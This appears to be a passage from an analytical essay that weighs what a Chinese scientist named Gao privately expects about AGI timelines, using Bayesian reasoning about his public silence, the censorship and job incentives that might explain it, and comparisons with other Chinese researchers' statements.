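Silence is evidence about a person's belief only if he would probably have spoken had he held it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that if Gao expected AGI within ten years, there was a one-in-twenty chance that he would say so in a party newspaper. A reader who began at even odds and found no such statement in the essay should then think it 49% likely that he expects AGI that soon. If there was instead an even chance that the searches would have found him saying so somewhere in eight years, the same reader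 should put the likelihood at 33%. The whole record is therefore better evidence than any single essay, but even a long silence leaves a substantial chance that he expects AGI soon.

Similarly, Gao's failure to say that AGI is distant doesn't show that he thinks it is near. A director asking for money to train large models has little reason to say that they won't lead to AGI for decades, even if he believes it.

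Censorship is not a good explanation for the missing date. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines and sometimes repeat messages when told to, but that they have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on an opinion. AGI seems to be one such subject. Zhu defined it at a major conference, and a state news site printed his definition along with his attack on the popular view. Huang says that AGI partly exists.

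Their jobs do give them more occasion to talk about AGI. Zhu directs an institute with "general artificial intelligence" in its name, so he can hardly avoid explaining the term. Gao runs a laboratory for networks and computing, and can talk at length about those instead. He has given a twenty-year estimate for the computing network, so he is willing to make long-range forecasts. That makes the lack of one for AGI slightly more interesting, though it may only mean that he knows more about networks.

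### The best-supported reading

"Undefined" is the best-supported of the three answers, because it doesn't depend on guessing what Gao meant by a phrase like "more distant future". He has published no date or threshold for AGI and no definition of his own. The one definition published under his name is in a paper whose ideas seem to be mostly other people's. This is fairly certain for his prominent public writing, but less so for his lectures and interviews.

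He probably also thinks, though this is less certain, that general AI is under way and that the largest effects of strong AI will come later. The evidence is a single essay in a genre where authors choose words for political as well as scientific reasons. He may also have used "general AI" and "strong AI" as loosely as Tan did, in which case the essay describes one process that has started and will have its main effects later. Either way, he was treating large models as the route by 2025, and the evidence that he favoured the brain-based route is a paper from four years earlier.

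Very little evidence indicates when he privately expects AGI. Both 2030 and 2045 would be consistent with everything he is known to have written as sole author.
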